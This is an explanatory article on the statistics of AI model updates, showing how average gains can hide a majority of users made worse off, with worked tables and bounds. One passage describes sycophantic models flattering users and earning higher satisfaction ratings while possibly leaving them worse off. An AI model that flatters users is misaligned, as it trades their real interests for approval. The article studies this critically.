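# Mean and median gains from an AI model update: when the average user outcome improves and most users are worse off

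## What it means for a model update to help users

A model update replaces one AI model with another in a product that people already use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Developers usually justify an update by comparing users' results under the two models, and they usually summarize the comparison as an average. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a statistical paper on measuring harm, points out that an intervention can improve outcomes on average and still harm some of the people who receive it. The size of the average gain does not show how many people are harmed, so a better average does not mean that most users are better off, though readers easily take it that way.

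The question matters because developers often withdraw the old model once the new one is out, so users who did better with the old one cannot go back. In November 2026, OpenAI set a date for retiring its chat model GPT-5.6 while it rolled out the successor, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of the old model consider the new one inferior. Neither these complaints nor a higher average score for GPT-6.2 would show how many users the change left worse off.

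Suppose five people use an AI assistant at work, and an all-knowing observer knows how many tasks each of them would finish next month with the old model and how many with the new one.

| User | Old model | New model | Difference for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | +50 |
| B | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| C | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| D | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| E | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| Mean of the column | 30 | 38 | +8 |
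| Median of the column | 30 | 36 | −2 |

User A might write in a language that the old model handled badly. The mean number of tasks finished rises from 30 to 38, but four of the five users finish fewer than they would have with the old model.

An *outcome* is one user's measured result under a model over a stated period, scored so that higher is better. An *individual effect* is a user's outcome under the new model minus that user's outcome under the old one. The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects, here +8 tasks, and the *median effect* is the middle individual effect when they are ranked, here −2. The *share made worse off*, which statisticians call the "fraction negatively affected", is the fraction of users whose individual effect is negative, here 80%. Kallus (2022) warns in *What's the Harm?* that even a change with an average effect of zero can hurt a sizable group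 and so should not be called "harmless".

The average effect has a convenient property. Write Y(new) and Y(old) for a user's outcomes under the two models. Then

mean of [Y(new) − Y(old)] = mean of Y(new) − mean of Y(old)

because the order in which one adds and subtracts makes no difference to a sum. One can therefore get the average effect from the two column means without knowing which entry belongs to whom. Medians and other quantiles generally lack this property, as *Absolute average and median treatment effects as causal estimands on metric spaces* (2024) notes. In the table the median outcome goes up by 6 while the median effect is −2. A developer who announced that the median user had gone from 30 tasks to 36 would in fact be comparing user C with user D. The slip is tempting, since the difference between two medians is much easier to estimate than the median effect, and Addanki and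 Bhandari (2024), in *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect*, observe that much earlier research estimated the former.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Users are better off with the new model" can mean at least four things: that the average user outcome rose, that more users gained than lost, that most users gained, or that nobody lost. Developers often don't specify which they mean. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at some settings because, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company had observed that "users prefer faster responses". That could mean all users, a bare majority, or users on average.

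The next table keeps the same five people and varies the individual effects.

| Effects on A, B, C, D, E | Average effect | Average rose | More gained than lost | Most gained | Nobody lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50, −2, −3, −4, −1 | +8 | yes | no | no | no |
| +50, −2, 0, 0, +2 | +10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| +50, −2, +3, +4, +5 | +12 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| +2, +2, +2, +2, −48 | −8 | no | yes | yes | no |
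| +50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +10 | yes | yes | no | yes |

The top row is the original example, in which the average rises but losers outnumber winners four to one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, includes inventing such a case as a homework problem. In the next row, two users gain, one loses and two see no difference, so winners outnumber losers even though most users gain nothing. This probably happens often in real products, where many people use the assistant too little for any update to change their results. In the middle row, four users gain but B does not.

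The claims can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, though. If four users gain two tasks each and user E loses nearly everything, most users have gained but the average has fallen. An update can also harm nobody while doing nothing for most people. Only two inferences are safe. If most users gained, then more gained than lost, and if nobody lost, then the average did not fall. With an odd number of users, "most users gained" also means the same as "the median effect is above zero".

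### One user, one observed outcome

The invented table lists two outcomes for each user in the same month, one under the old model and one under the new. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. Each user has both before the month begins, but then works with only one of the models. The outcome under the other is never observed, so a real dataset would be missing half of the outcomes in the table.

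Comparing the same person before and after the update does not reveal the missing outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of someone who takes no aspirin and still has a headache, then later takes aspirin and the headache goes away. The headache might have gone away by then without the aspirin, so for the purpose of the experiment, the person at the earlier time and the person at the later time are two different units, each with one outcome missing. Likewise, if user C finishes 30 tasks in April with the old model and 27 in May with the new one, the drop may have happened because May was a slow month.

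A developer can estimate the two column means from different people. An *A/B test* assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for the model they use, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Letting users choose their model would bias the estimate. The textbook illustrates this by simulating 500 patients for whom a treatment has an average effect of about −0.5. If an imaginary perfect doctor treats exactly the patients whom the treatment will not harm, the difference between treated and untreated patients is about +2.17. If the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is about −0.55, close to the true average effect. Users who volunteer for a new model resemble the patients the perfect doctor treats, to the extent that they can guess whether the model will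 suit them.

Microsoft runs tests of this kind on GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, as described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The team randomly selected a small fraction of eligible users of the code editor VS Code and randomly assigned them in equal proportions to the current production model or a candidate replacement. Each experiment ran for between 5 and 14 days. For most measures, the team computed a figure for each user and then compared the group averages. One candidate, together with changes to the editor software around it, reduced the number of suggestions that programmers explicitly dismissed by about 10% per user, although the result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even if the reduction is real, a minority of programmers who used to dismiss a great many suggestions could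 account for all of it, while the majority now dismiss slightly more than before. The share of programmers made worse off is unknown because no programmer was in both groups.

This scheme makes two assumptions. The first is that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which model other users have. This fails if, for instance, programmers on one team build on each other's code. The second is that "the new model" means one definite thing. In the Copilot experiment, the candidate model came with its own settings for when and how suggestions appear, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the model and the settings.

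### Better than what, at what, and for how long

An individual effect is a difference between two outcomes, so whether a user is "worse off" depends on the *baseline*, the alternative to which the new model is compared. The old model is the natural baseline for an update, but developers do not always use it. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the average user of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for companies, reports that AI saves 40 to 60 minutes a day. The baseline for that figure is work without AI. Someone who saved an hour a day with the previous model and saves 50 minutes with GPT-5.2 is within that range but is worse off because of the update.

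A trial in Turkish high schools shows how the measured benefit of an update depends on what it is compared with. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave one group of maths students a plain chatbot, GPT Base, and another group GPT Tutor, which offers hints and avoids giving the answer. A third group had only their textbooks and notes. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the third group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the third group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. If a school replaced GPT Base with GPT Tutor, average exam scores would rise by about a fifth, but only to about the level of students who had never had AI. These averages don't show how many individual students did better.

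A rival product is a third possible baseline, and often a hard one to beat. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomised 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The therapy chatbot's users improved more than people who received no intervention on one of two depression questionnaires. They did not do significantly better than ChatGPT's users on any measure, though a pilot of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

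The choice of baseline matters even more when a developer ships a series of updates and compares each with the one before. *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) constructs a medical example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis and ranks the possible results from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
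| No treatment | one-sixth of patients at 1, five-sixths at 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | half at 2, half at 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | five-sixths at 3, one-sixth at 6 | 3.5 |

No matter how the results are distributed among patients, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics benefits at least half of them, and so does switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of the patients are worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Similarly, a developer could release two updates, truthfully report after each that at least half of users gained, and leave most users worse off than before the first update.

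Average effects cannot form a cycle like this because, for the same users, outcome and period, the average effects of two successive updates add up to the average effect of both together. Those conditions are strict. The Copilot team, which replaced its models in two phases, declined to combine the results because the experiments had used different baselines, samples of users and lengths of time.

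One weakness of averages is that they depend on how the outcome is scored. When Sawant and Stensrud rescore the six results as 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have the best average and no treatment has the worst. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the options reverses exactly. Both scales keep the results in the same order from worst to best, so the share of patients who do better under one option than another stays the same.

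More often, the problem is which outcome the developer measures. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average and their own likelihood of returning to the model 13% higher. A developer who measured satisfaction or return visits would record an improvement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that when 500 people were offered three unlabelled chatbots, a majority (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in the paper's sycophantic condition reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. That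 result was exploratory and a group average, so it doesn't establish that most people who like a sycophantic model are worse off for it. It is enough to show that developers need separate evidence that users are better off, beyond evidence that they prefer the model.

Measuring outcomes at a different time can also reverse the result. During practice sessions with AI, the Turkish students with GPT Base outperformed the group without AI by 48%, and those with GPT Tutor did so by 127%. The GPT Base group fell behind only on the exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a similar reversal within one experiment. People with an AI assistant solved more of the first 12 problems than people without one. After losing the assistant, they solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more, although unequal dropout may have inflated the gap.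 By contrast, in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gains carried over to a follow-up without AI, and there was no evidence of harm to participants with either more or less education. That follow-up came immediately after the main task, so it measured short-run performance, not lasting skill.

The right period to measure depends on the user. A pupil who faces an exam without AI has reason to care about the unassisted score, while an office worker who will always have the assistant may not. Microsoft chose the length of its Copilot experiments to reflect sustained use and to even out differences between days of the week. Two weeks is long enough for that, but it is a short time for finding out whether a programmer's own skills are improving or declining.

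## How far the average and the majority can diverge

Suppose a developer replaces the model behind an assistant and scores each user's outcomes over a month in points. Of 100 users, 90 score 1 point lower than they would have with the old model, and the other 10 score 20 points higher. The gains add up to 200 points and the losses to 90, so the average effect is (200 − 90)/100 = +1.1 points. The median effect is −1 point, and 90% of users are worse off.

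Whether that share could be even higher depends on how much a single user can gain, because the winners' points have to cover everyone else's losses and still leave 110 over. Let p be the share made worse off and m the average effect. If each loser loses at least d points and nobody gains more than G, the losers contribute at most −dp to the average and everyone else contributes at most G(1 − p). So

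m ≤ G(1 − p) − dp, which rearranges to p ≤ (G − m)/(G + d).

With G = 20, d = 1 and m = 1.1, the limit is 18.9/21, or exactly 90%, so the example is as lopsided as it can be with those values. *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar, 2019) proves the same result, which it calls the reverse Markov inequality, and applies it to exam marks. If the highest possible mark is 100 and the average is 75, at most half of the students can have scored 50 or less.

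The next table keeps the average effect at +1.1 and the smallest loss at 1 point, and varies the largest possible gain.

| Largest possible gain | Highest possible share made worse off |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |

If gains have no ceiling, the average can be positive with any share of losers below 100%. A majority of losers is impossible only when the ceiling G is at most 2m + d, here 3.2 points, which means that nobody can gain much more than twice the average. Few outcomes that developers care about, such as hours saved or money earned, have a ceiling that low.

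A rating scale limits how far the average and the majority can diverge, but the limit is loose. On a scale of one to five stars, no user's rating can rise by more than four stars, and the smallest possible drop is one star. If the average rises by 0.1 star, as many as 78% of users could still rate the new model lower than the old one. This would happen if 78 of every 100 users lowered their rating by one star and the other 22 raised theirs from one star to five. The average would have to rise by at least 1.5 stars to rule out lower ratings from a majority of users.

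The same formula limits how many users can lose a lot. In the 90/10 example, with gains still capped at 20 points, at most 63% of users could lose 10 points or more, and at most 47% could lose 20 or more. If losses can be arbitrarily small, the limit rises to almost 95%. When a very high share of users lose, most of them may therefore lose too little to notice. Reversing every sign in the example produces rare but large losses, with 90 users gaining a point and 10 losing 20.

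### Yes/no outcomes

The average and the majority diverge differently when each user's outcome is either yes (scored 1) or no (scored 0), such as whether the user solved a problem or renewed a subscription. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, sort the patients in a medical trial into four types, and users of an AI model fall into the same four.

| Old model | New model | Individual effect | Type |
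|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | fails either way |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | helped |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | hurt |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | succeeds either way |

When every gain and every loss has a size of 1, the average effect m equals the share of users helped minus the share hurt, so a positive average means that more users gained than lost. The two shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the share hurt is at most (1 − m)/2, which is the general limit with G and d both equal to 1. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates (2025)* describes a drug that helps 80% of a group and harms the other 20%. The average effect is +0.6 and the limit is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%, so the drug harms as many people as a treatment with that average can.

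The small improvements that updates often bring put only a loose limit on how many users were helped or hurt. Suppose the success rate rises by 4 percentage points. The new model may have helped 4% of users and made no difference to the other 96%, or it may have helped 52% and hurt 48%. The rise shows that more users were helped than hurt, but it would have to exceed 50 points to show by itself that most users gained.

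When the average effect is zero, up to half of the users can still be hurt. In an example from Kallus, each person's outcomes with and without the treatment are like two independent tosses of a fair coin, so the average effect is zero and a quarter of people are worse off. *Path-specific harm decomposition* gives an example in which a treatment works through two channels. In a software version of that example, half of the users succeed at the start, and an update changes first the model and then the interface. The new model turns every success into a failure and every failure into a success, and the new interface turns them all back. Each change hurts half of the users, but the update as a whole affects nobody. A developer therefore can't add up the shares of users hurt by each part of an update to get the share hurt by the whole update.

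The rule that winners outnumber losers also holds only when each user has a single yes/no outcome. If the developer records 100 tasks for each user, the outcome is a number of successes between 0 and 100, and the average can again rise while most users do worse. For example, ninety users might go from 80 successes to 79 while ten go from 50 to 70.

### What the spread of effects rules out

Even when effects can be any size, the shape of their distribution may limit how far the average and the majority diverge. If individual effects are symmetric around their mean, then for every user whose effect is, for example, 5 points above the average, another user's is 5 points below it. The mean and the median are then equal, so if the average effect is positive, at least half of the users gained.

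The effects on individual users have to be symmetric to ensure that a higher mean doesn't leave most users worse off. Symmetric outcomes under each model are not enough. Suppose five users would finish 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tasks with the old model and 55, 15, 25, 35 and 45, respectively, with the new one. Both sets of outcomes are symmetric around their means, and the mean rises from 30 to 35, but four of the five users finish five fewer tasks.

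Without symmetry, one can still get a limit from the standard deviation of the individual effects, s, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. Harold Hotelling and Leonard Solomons showed in 1932 that the mean and the median never differ by more than one standard deviation. Maruyama (2023), in *A sharper bound of the Hotelling-Solomons inequality*, gives a proof that fits on one line:

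|mean − median| ≤ average distance from the median ≤ average distance from the mean ≤ s.

The first step holds because distances above and below the median partly cancel unless one drops their signs. The second holds because no value has a smaller average distance to the data than the median. The third holds because the standard deviation squares the distances, which gives the large ones extra weight.

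In the 90/10 example, the standard deviation s is 6.3 points and the gap between mean and median is 2.1 points, a third of the maximum. For 100 users, Maruyama gives a slightly lower maximum of 0.98 standard deviations. The gap reaches this maximum when 51 users share one low value and the other 49 share one high value. So, relative to the standard deviation, the median can be further from the mean when 51% of users are worse off than it is in the 90/10 example.

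It follows that if the average effect is larger than s, the median effect is positive. Cantelli's inequality, from 1928, goes further and limits the share of users who lose or see no change:

share who do not gain ≤ s²/(s² + m²).

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof of the limit. Let v = m/s, and for each user let Z = (m − individual effect)/s, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For every user who does not gain, Z is at least v, so the ratio (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. For everyone else the square is at least 0. The average of the squares over all users is therefore at least as large as the share who do not gain. This average equals 1/(1 + v²), which is the limit written in terms of v.

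For the 90/10 example, the limit is 39.69/(39.69 + 1.21), or 97%. This is higher than the true 90% because the formula allows losses of any size. In the extreme case, 97% of users are at exactly zero and 3% gain about 37 points. Moving the 97% slightly below zero would make them all worse off but barely change the average. If we also assume that every loser loses at least 1 point, m + 1 replaces m in the formula and the limit drops to exactly 90%.

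Ion and colleagues also derive tighter limits for distributions with a known shape. A single-peaked distribution is densest in one region and thins out on both sides. The table shows the highest possible share of users who do not gain.

| Average effect divided by s | Any shape | Single-peaked | Symmetric | Symmetric and single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 95% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 73% | 50% | 36% |
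| 1 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 21% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 12.5% | 6% |

When the average effect is small compared with the spread, assuming a symmetric distribution does most to limit the share of users who could be worse off. Assuming only a single peak hardly limits it. Neither assumption is safe for a model update, since an update that fixes one language or breaks one feature may give a small group of users much larger gains or losses than everyone else.

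In these limits, s is the standard deviation of the effects across users. Developers can easily calculate the standard deviation of the outcomes, but the two can differ. In the example with five evenly spaced users, the standard deviation of the outcomes is about 14 tasks under either model, while the standard deviation of the effects is 20. Putting 14 into Cantelli's formula would give a limit that is too low.

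### The choice of scale

As with the tuberculosis treatments, the choice of scale can decide which option has the better average. For example, two freelancers might use an AI tool at work. The first would earn 100 with the old model and 130 with the new one, and the second would earn 20 with the old model and 8 with the new one. The new model raises their average earnings by 9.

Measuring income in natural logarithms makes equal steps stand for equal proportions. On this scale the first freelancer gains 0.26 and the second loses 0.92, so the average effect is −0.33. The 60% loss outweighs the 30% gain, although the gain is larger in money. The average percentage change is also negative, at −15%. From the same four numbers, one analyst could truthfully report that average income rose, and another that freelancers' incomes fell by an average of 15%.

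On either scale, one freelancer gained and one lost. Rescaling outcomes without changing their order never changes that count or, with an odd number of users, the sign of the median effect. This is an advantage of counting people, but the count ignores how much each person gained or lost. The right scale for an average depends on its purpose. A platform that takes a cut of the freelancers' earnings has reason to look at the total in money, while someone concerned with how the freelancers live may think 12 matters more to a person who earns 20 than 30 does to a person who earns 100.

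A rescaling that merges different outcomes can change how many users count as better or worse off. Suppose the 90 losers in the main example go from 71 points to 70, the 10 winners go from 50 to 70, and the developer records only whether each user reaches 60. Ten users go from no to yes and nobody goes from yes to no. The yes/no rule holds for this new outcome only because the measure doesn't record the 90 small losses.

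### Gains and losses that compound

The average outcome and the majority's outcome can also diverge over time, even when all users start out the same and face the same odds. The physicist Ole Peters illustrates this with a game in which a player repeatedly stakes all their money on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails by 0.6.

Heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6, so the average gain from one round is 5%. After ten rounds, the mean is 1.05 to the tenth power, or 1.63 times the original stake. But a player who gets one head and one tail, in either order, has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the money they had before. The median player gets five of each and ends up with 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59 times the stake. A player needs at least six heads to come out ahead, so 638 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, or 62%, end in a loss.

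A few lucky players account for the high mean. After ten rounds, the roughly 5% who get at least eight heads hold 42% of all the money, while the 62% who have lost money hold 13%. The imbalance grows with more rounds. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network (2024)* describes an eventual state in which nearly everyone has negligible wealth and a few exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average.

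If the player instead bets the original stake in every round, borrowing if necessary, heads adds 0.5 and tails subtracts 0.4, so the results add up rather than multiply.

| | Staking everything each time | Betting the same amount each time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean after 10 rounds | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Median after 10 rounds | 0.59 | 1.50 |
| Players behind after 10 rounds | 62% | 38% |
| Players behind after 100 rounds | 86% | 14% |

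Most everyday uses of AI, such as translating a menu, looking up a fact or summarising a report, probably resemble the right-hand column. If an assistant drafts a bad email on Monday, that does not change how much it can help on Tuesday. When such results vary by luck and each user has the same favourable odds, more and more users gain overall as they keep using the assistant.

Results compound only when each one sets the stake for the next. The clearest case is an assistant that manages someone's savings. Another is a model that sets prices for a shop owner who buys next month's stock with this month's profits. Peters counts education among the things with compounding returns, so the effects of a tutoring model might also compound, if a pupil who misunderstands one lesson learns less from the next. The effects of an AI agent's changes to software may compound too, when it builds each change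 on its earlier ones. These last two cases are conjectures, and the size of any effect would have to be measured.

Compounding does not hurt the majority if the swings are small. A game that multiplies money by 1.15 or 0.95 has the same 5% average gain per round, but one head and one tail together leave the player 9% ahead, so the median rises. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, uses a standard stock price model that shows the trade-off more generally. In this model, the mean price grows at the rate μ and the median at μ − σ²/2, where σ is the price's volatility. The median falls while the mean rises whenever μ is positive but less than σ²/2.

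Repeated use also doesn't make the majority better off when the differences between users are lasting. In the 90/10 example, if the new model suits the same ten people every month, after ten months those ten are each up 200 points and the other 90 are each down 10. The share made worse off stays at 90% however long they use the model.

Both sides of the debate over Peters's work accept the arithmetic of the coin game, but they disagree about ergodicity economics, the approach he builds on it. A process is *ergodic* if the average over many people at one moment equals the average for one person over the long run, which is not true of wealth in the coin game. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, propose judging a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. They write that this removes the need for a utility function, the standard device for describing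 how much a person values different amounts of money. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that the standard theory "fails on its own terms".

The main criticism is that the growth rule is a special case of the theory it is meant to replace. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* itself explains that the long-run outcome of the coin game matches the expected value of the logarithm of wealth. Under expected utility theory, a person with logarithmic utility should maximise that same value. Toda shows the overlap with an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe account that pays a rate r. Under the growth rule, every investor puts the fraction (μ − r)/σ² into stocks. Expected utility theory divides this fraction by a measure of the investor's risk aversion, so the two agree only when that measure is 1.

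Toda concedes that this objection won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory, but also objects that the approach makes few testable predictions. Economists can work out how a person should save and invest at each stage of life and check the answer against data, while Toda found no comparable answer from the growth rule. Bouchaud and Farmer are friendlier critics. *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality* rejects part of Peters's attack on economics but traces the vast inequality of wealth to a closely related property. In *The Peters Paradox*, Farmer points out that the coin is an ordinary fair coin and that Peters is really asking how wealth is distributed among people who keep playing.

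## Why an A/B test cannot count the users who lost

An A/B test produces two lists of outcomes, one for each model, and nothing links the entries in one list to those in the other. Suppose a very large user base consists of five equal groups, A to E, whose members would finish 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tasks respectively with the old model. With the new model, a fifth of all users would finish 1 task, a fifth would finish 2, a fifth 3, a fifth 4 and a fifth 10. The table shows two ways this could happen.

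| Group | Old model | New model, if nobody loses | Effect | New model, if four groups lose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | +9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 5 | 10 | +5 | 4 | −1 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |

Either group E gains 5 tasks and nobody loses, or group A gains 9 and the other 80% of users lose one each. In both cases, an A/B test would show outcomes of 1 to 5 in equal proportions among users of the old model, and outcomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in equal proportions among users of the new one. A bigger test would estimate these proportions more precisely, but it still could not distinguish the two cases.

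There are 120 ways to match the five old outcomes with the five new ones. One of them has no losing group, 26 have one, 66 have two, 26 have three and one has four. Most users are worse off in only 27 of the 120, but this doesn't show that a majority of losers is unlikely, because nothing in the test supports treating every matching as equally probable. The test also can't determine whether the median effect is positive or negative. If groups C, D and E each lose two tasks while A goes from 1 to 4 and B from 2 to 10, the median effect is −2. In other matchings, it is as high as +2.

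Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. An A/B test identifies the average effect, but not the median effect or the share of users made worse off. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this, even about randomised trials.

### Why a cleverer design does not help

Addanki and Bhandari prove that a developer cannot learn more about how many users lost by assigning users more cleverly, for instance by choosing each user's model based on earlier results. They compare two populations with yes/no outcomes.

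| | Nobody is hurt | A third are hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Fail with either model | 1/3 | 0 |
| Helped by the new model | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hurt by the new model | 0 | 1/3 |
| Succeed with either model | 1/3 | 0 |
| Success rate, old model | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Success rate, new model | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Median effect | 0 | +1 |

Assigning users one at a time, and using earlier results to choose each assignment, does not help distinguish the two populations. In both, the chance of success is two-thirds for a user given the new model and one-third for a user given the old one. With any such procedure, a given sequence of assignments and results is therefore as likely in one population as in the other, and so is a given final estimate of the median effect. If the procedure usually gives the right answer for one population, it must usually give the wrong answer for the other.

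The median effect is higher in the population where a third of users are hurt, so even a developer who somehow learned it could not use it to count the users who lost.

The proof relies on each user trying only one model, so it doesn't apply to replaying the same prompt through both, though that compares answers and not users' outcomes. Within an A/B test, one can still ask how far off an estimate of the median has to be. Addanki and Bhandari measure the error in ranks. If the procedure answers 0 and a third of users are in fact hurt, then 0 falls at the 33rd percentile of individual effects, 17 points from the middle. If it answers +1 and nobody is hurt, +1 starts at the 67th percentile, which is just as far off. No yes/no example is worse than this one. With k possible outcome levels, the unavoidable error in the worst case is

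½ × (2k − 3)/(2k − 1).

For a rating from one to five stars, this is 39 percentile points, so in the worst case the best available estimate of the "median" effect on ratings could be anywhere from the 11th to the 89th percentile.

### Comparing medians and other quantiles

In the opening example, both groups have a median of 3, so the difference between their medians is zero, but the median effect could be anywhere from −2 to +2.

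Comparing medians can also mislead, because most users can be worse off even when outcomes improve at every percentile. Suppose users in three equal groups would finish 1, 3 and 5 tasks with the old model and 6, 2 and 4, respectively, with the new one. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new outcomes are 2, 4 and 6, so the lowest, middle and highest outcomes have each risen by one task, as has the mean. But two-thirds of users finish one task fewer than they would have with the old model.

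Economists call the difference between two groups' outcomes at a given percentile a *quantile treatment effect*. Like the difference between medians, it describes the population and not the individuals in it, as *Absolute average and median treatment effects as causal estimands on metric spaces* explains. For example, Fava (2026), in *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, cites a microcredit study that found a negative effect on business profits at the 10th percentile. This does not necessarily mean that the loans hurt the businesses that would have been least profitable without them.

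A developer who wants fewer users to get very poor results can still use quantile effects to check whether the lowest percentiles have risen, regardless of which users are in them.

### Comparing random pairs of users

The chance that a randomly chosen user of the new model does better than a randomly chosen user of the old one can also mislead, because it can exceed one-half when most users are worse off. In the example with three groups, there are nine equally likely pairs. A new outcome of 6 is higher than all three old outcomes, 4 is higher than two of them and 2 is higher than one, so the user of the new model does better in six of the nine pairs. Two-thirds of users do worse with the new model, but this figure is easily misread as two-thirds doing better. The statistician David Hand described this problem, now called Hand's paradox, in 1992.

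The figure can also be wrong in the other direction. If two-thirds of users go from 2 tasks to 3 and the rest fall from 4 to 1, most users gain. But a random new-model user does better than a random old-model user only when their outcomes are 3 and 2 respectively, which happens in four out of nine pairs.

Medical researchers routinely make such comparisons. They pair treated patients with untreated ones, decide who fared better in each pair, and report the *win ratio*, which is the number of wins for treated patients divided by the number of losses. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, mention a trial of the drug empagliflozin with a win ratio of 1.38, or a 58% chance of winning, excluding ties. They warn that even a 60% chance "does not mean that a majority of the population would benefit". *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite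 Endpoints* (2025) describes a similar problem in kidney trials. Patients want to know whether they would do better with the treatment than without it, but the win ratio compares them with other patients.

Even and Josse propose pairing people who share recorded traits. This gives the right answer of two-thirds if a developer's records separate the users who go from 2 to 3 from those who fall from 4 to 1. The choice of pairs matters in practice. In a trial of a brain-injury drug with over 12,000 patients, Even and Josse's measure gave a statistically significant result and the traditional comparison did not.

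Matching users on traits does not fully solve the problem. Suppose half of a group of similar users would renew their subscriptions and half would not, whichever model they had. The update affects none of them, but in a quarter of random pairs the old-model user renews and the new-model user doesn't. An analyst who treated each pair as a single user would wrongly conclude that the update had hurt 25% of users.

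### Bounds for yes/no outcomes

An A/B test does limit the share made worse off, and for yes/no outcomes the limits take only a few lines to derive. Let p(old) and p(new) be the success rates under the two models. Everyone hurt by the update succeeds with the old model and fails with the new one. The share hurt therefore can't exceed p(old), the share who succeed with the old model, or 1 − p(new), the share who fail with the new one. In the other direction, at most p(new) of all users succeed with both models, so if p(old) is larger, the remaining p(old) − p(new) must be hurt. Together:

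max{0, p(old) − p(new)} ≤ share hurt ≤ min{p(old), 1 − p(new)}.

These are the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*. They are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is possible given the two success rates.

If an update raises retention from 60% to 65%, the share of users hurt is between 0% and 35%, the smaller of the 60% who stay with the old model and the 35% who leave with the new one. The share helped is always 5 points higher, so it is between 5% and 40%. The test therefore disproves the claim that most users benefit in terms of retention, but it can't show whether anyone was hurt. At the upper limits, 40% of users stay only because of the new model, 35% leave only because of it, and 25% stay regardless.

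Splitting users by a recorded trait can narrow the range. Suppose half the users use the product mainly for writing and the other half mainly for coding. The developer applies the formula to each half and averages the two results.

| Users | Retained, old model | Retained, new model | Lowest share hurt | Highest share hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 80% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Coders | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
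| Everyone | 60% | 65% | 5% | 35% |

Retention among writers falls by 10 points, so the update must have hurt at least a tenth of them, or 5% of all users. This harm was not visible in the overall average. The upper limit on the share of users hurt stays the same, because the share who leave with the new model sets it in both halves.

A different trait could lower the upper limit. Suppose that half of the users are regulars, whose retention is 95% with either model, and half are casual users, whose retention rises from 25% to 35%. At most 5% of regulars can have been hurt, because only 5% leave with the new model. At most 25% of casual users can have been hurt, because only 25% would have stayed with the old one. The overall upper limit therefore drops from 35% to 15%. This trait lowers the upper limit because it helps predict who would stay with either model. A trait raises the lower limit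 if it picks out users whose results get worse on average.

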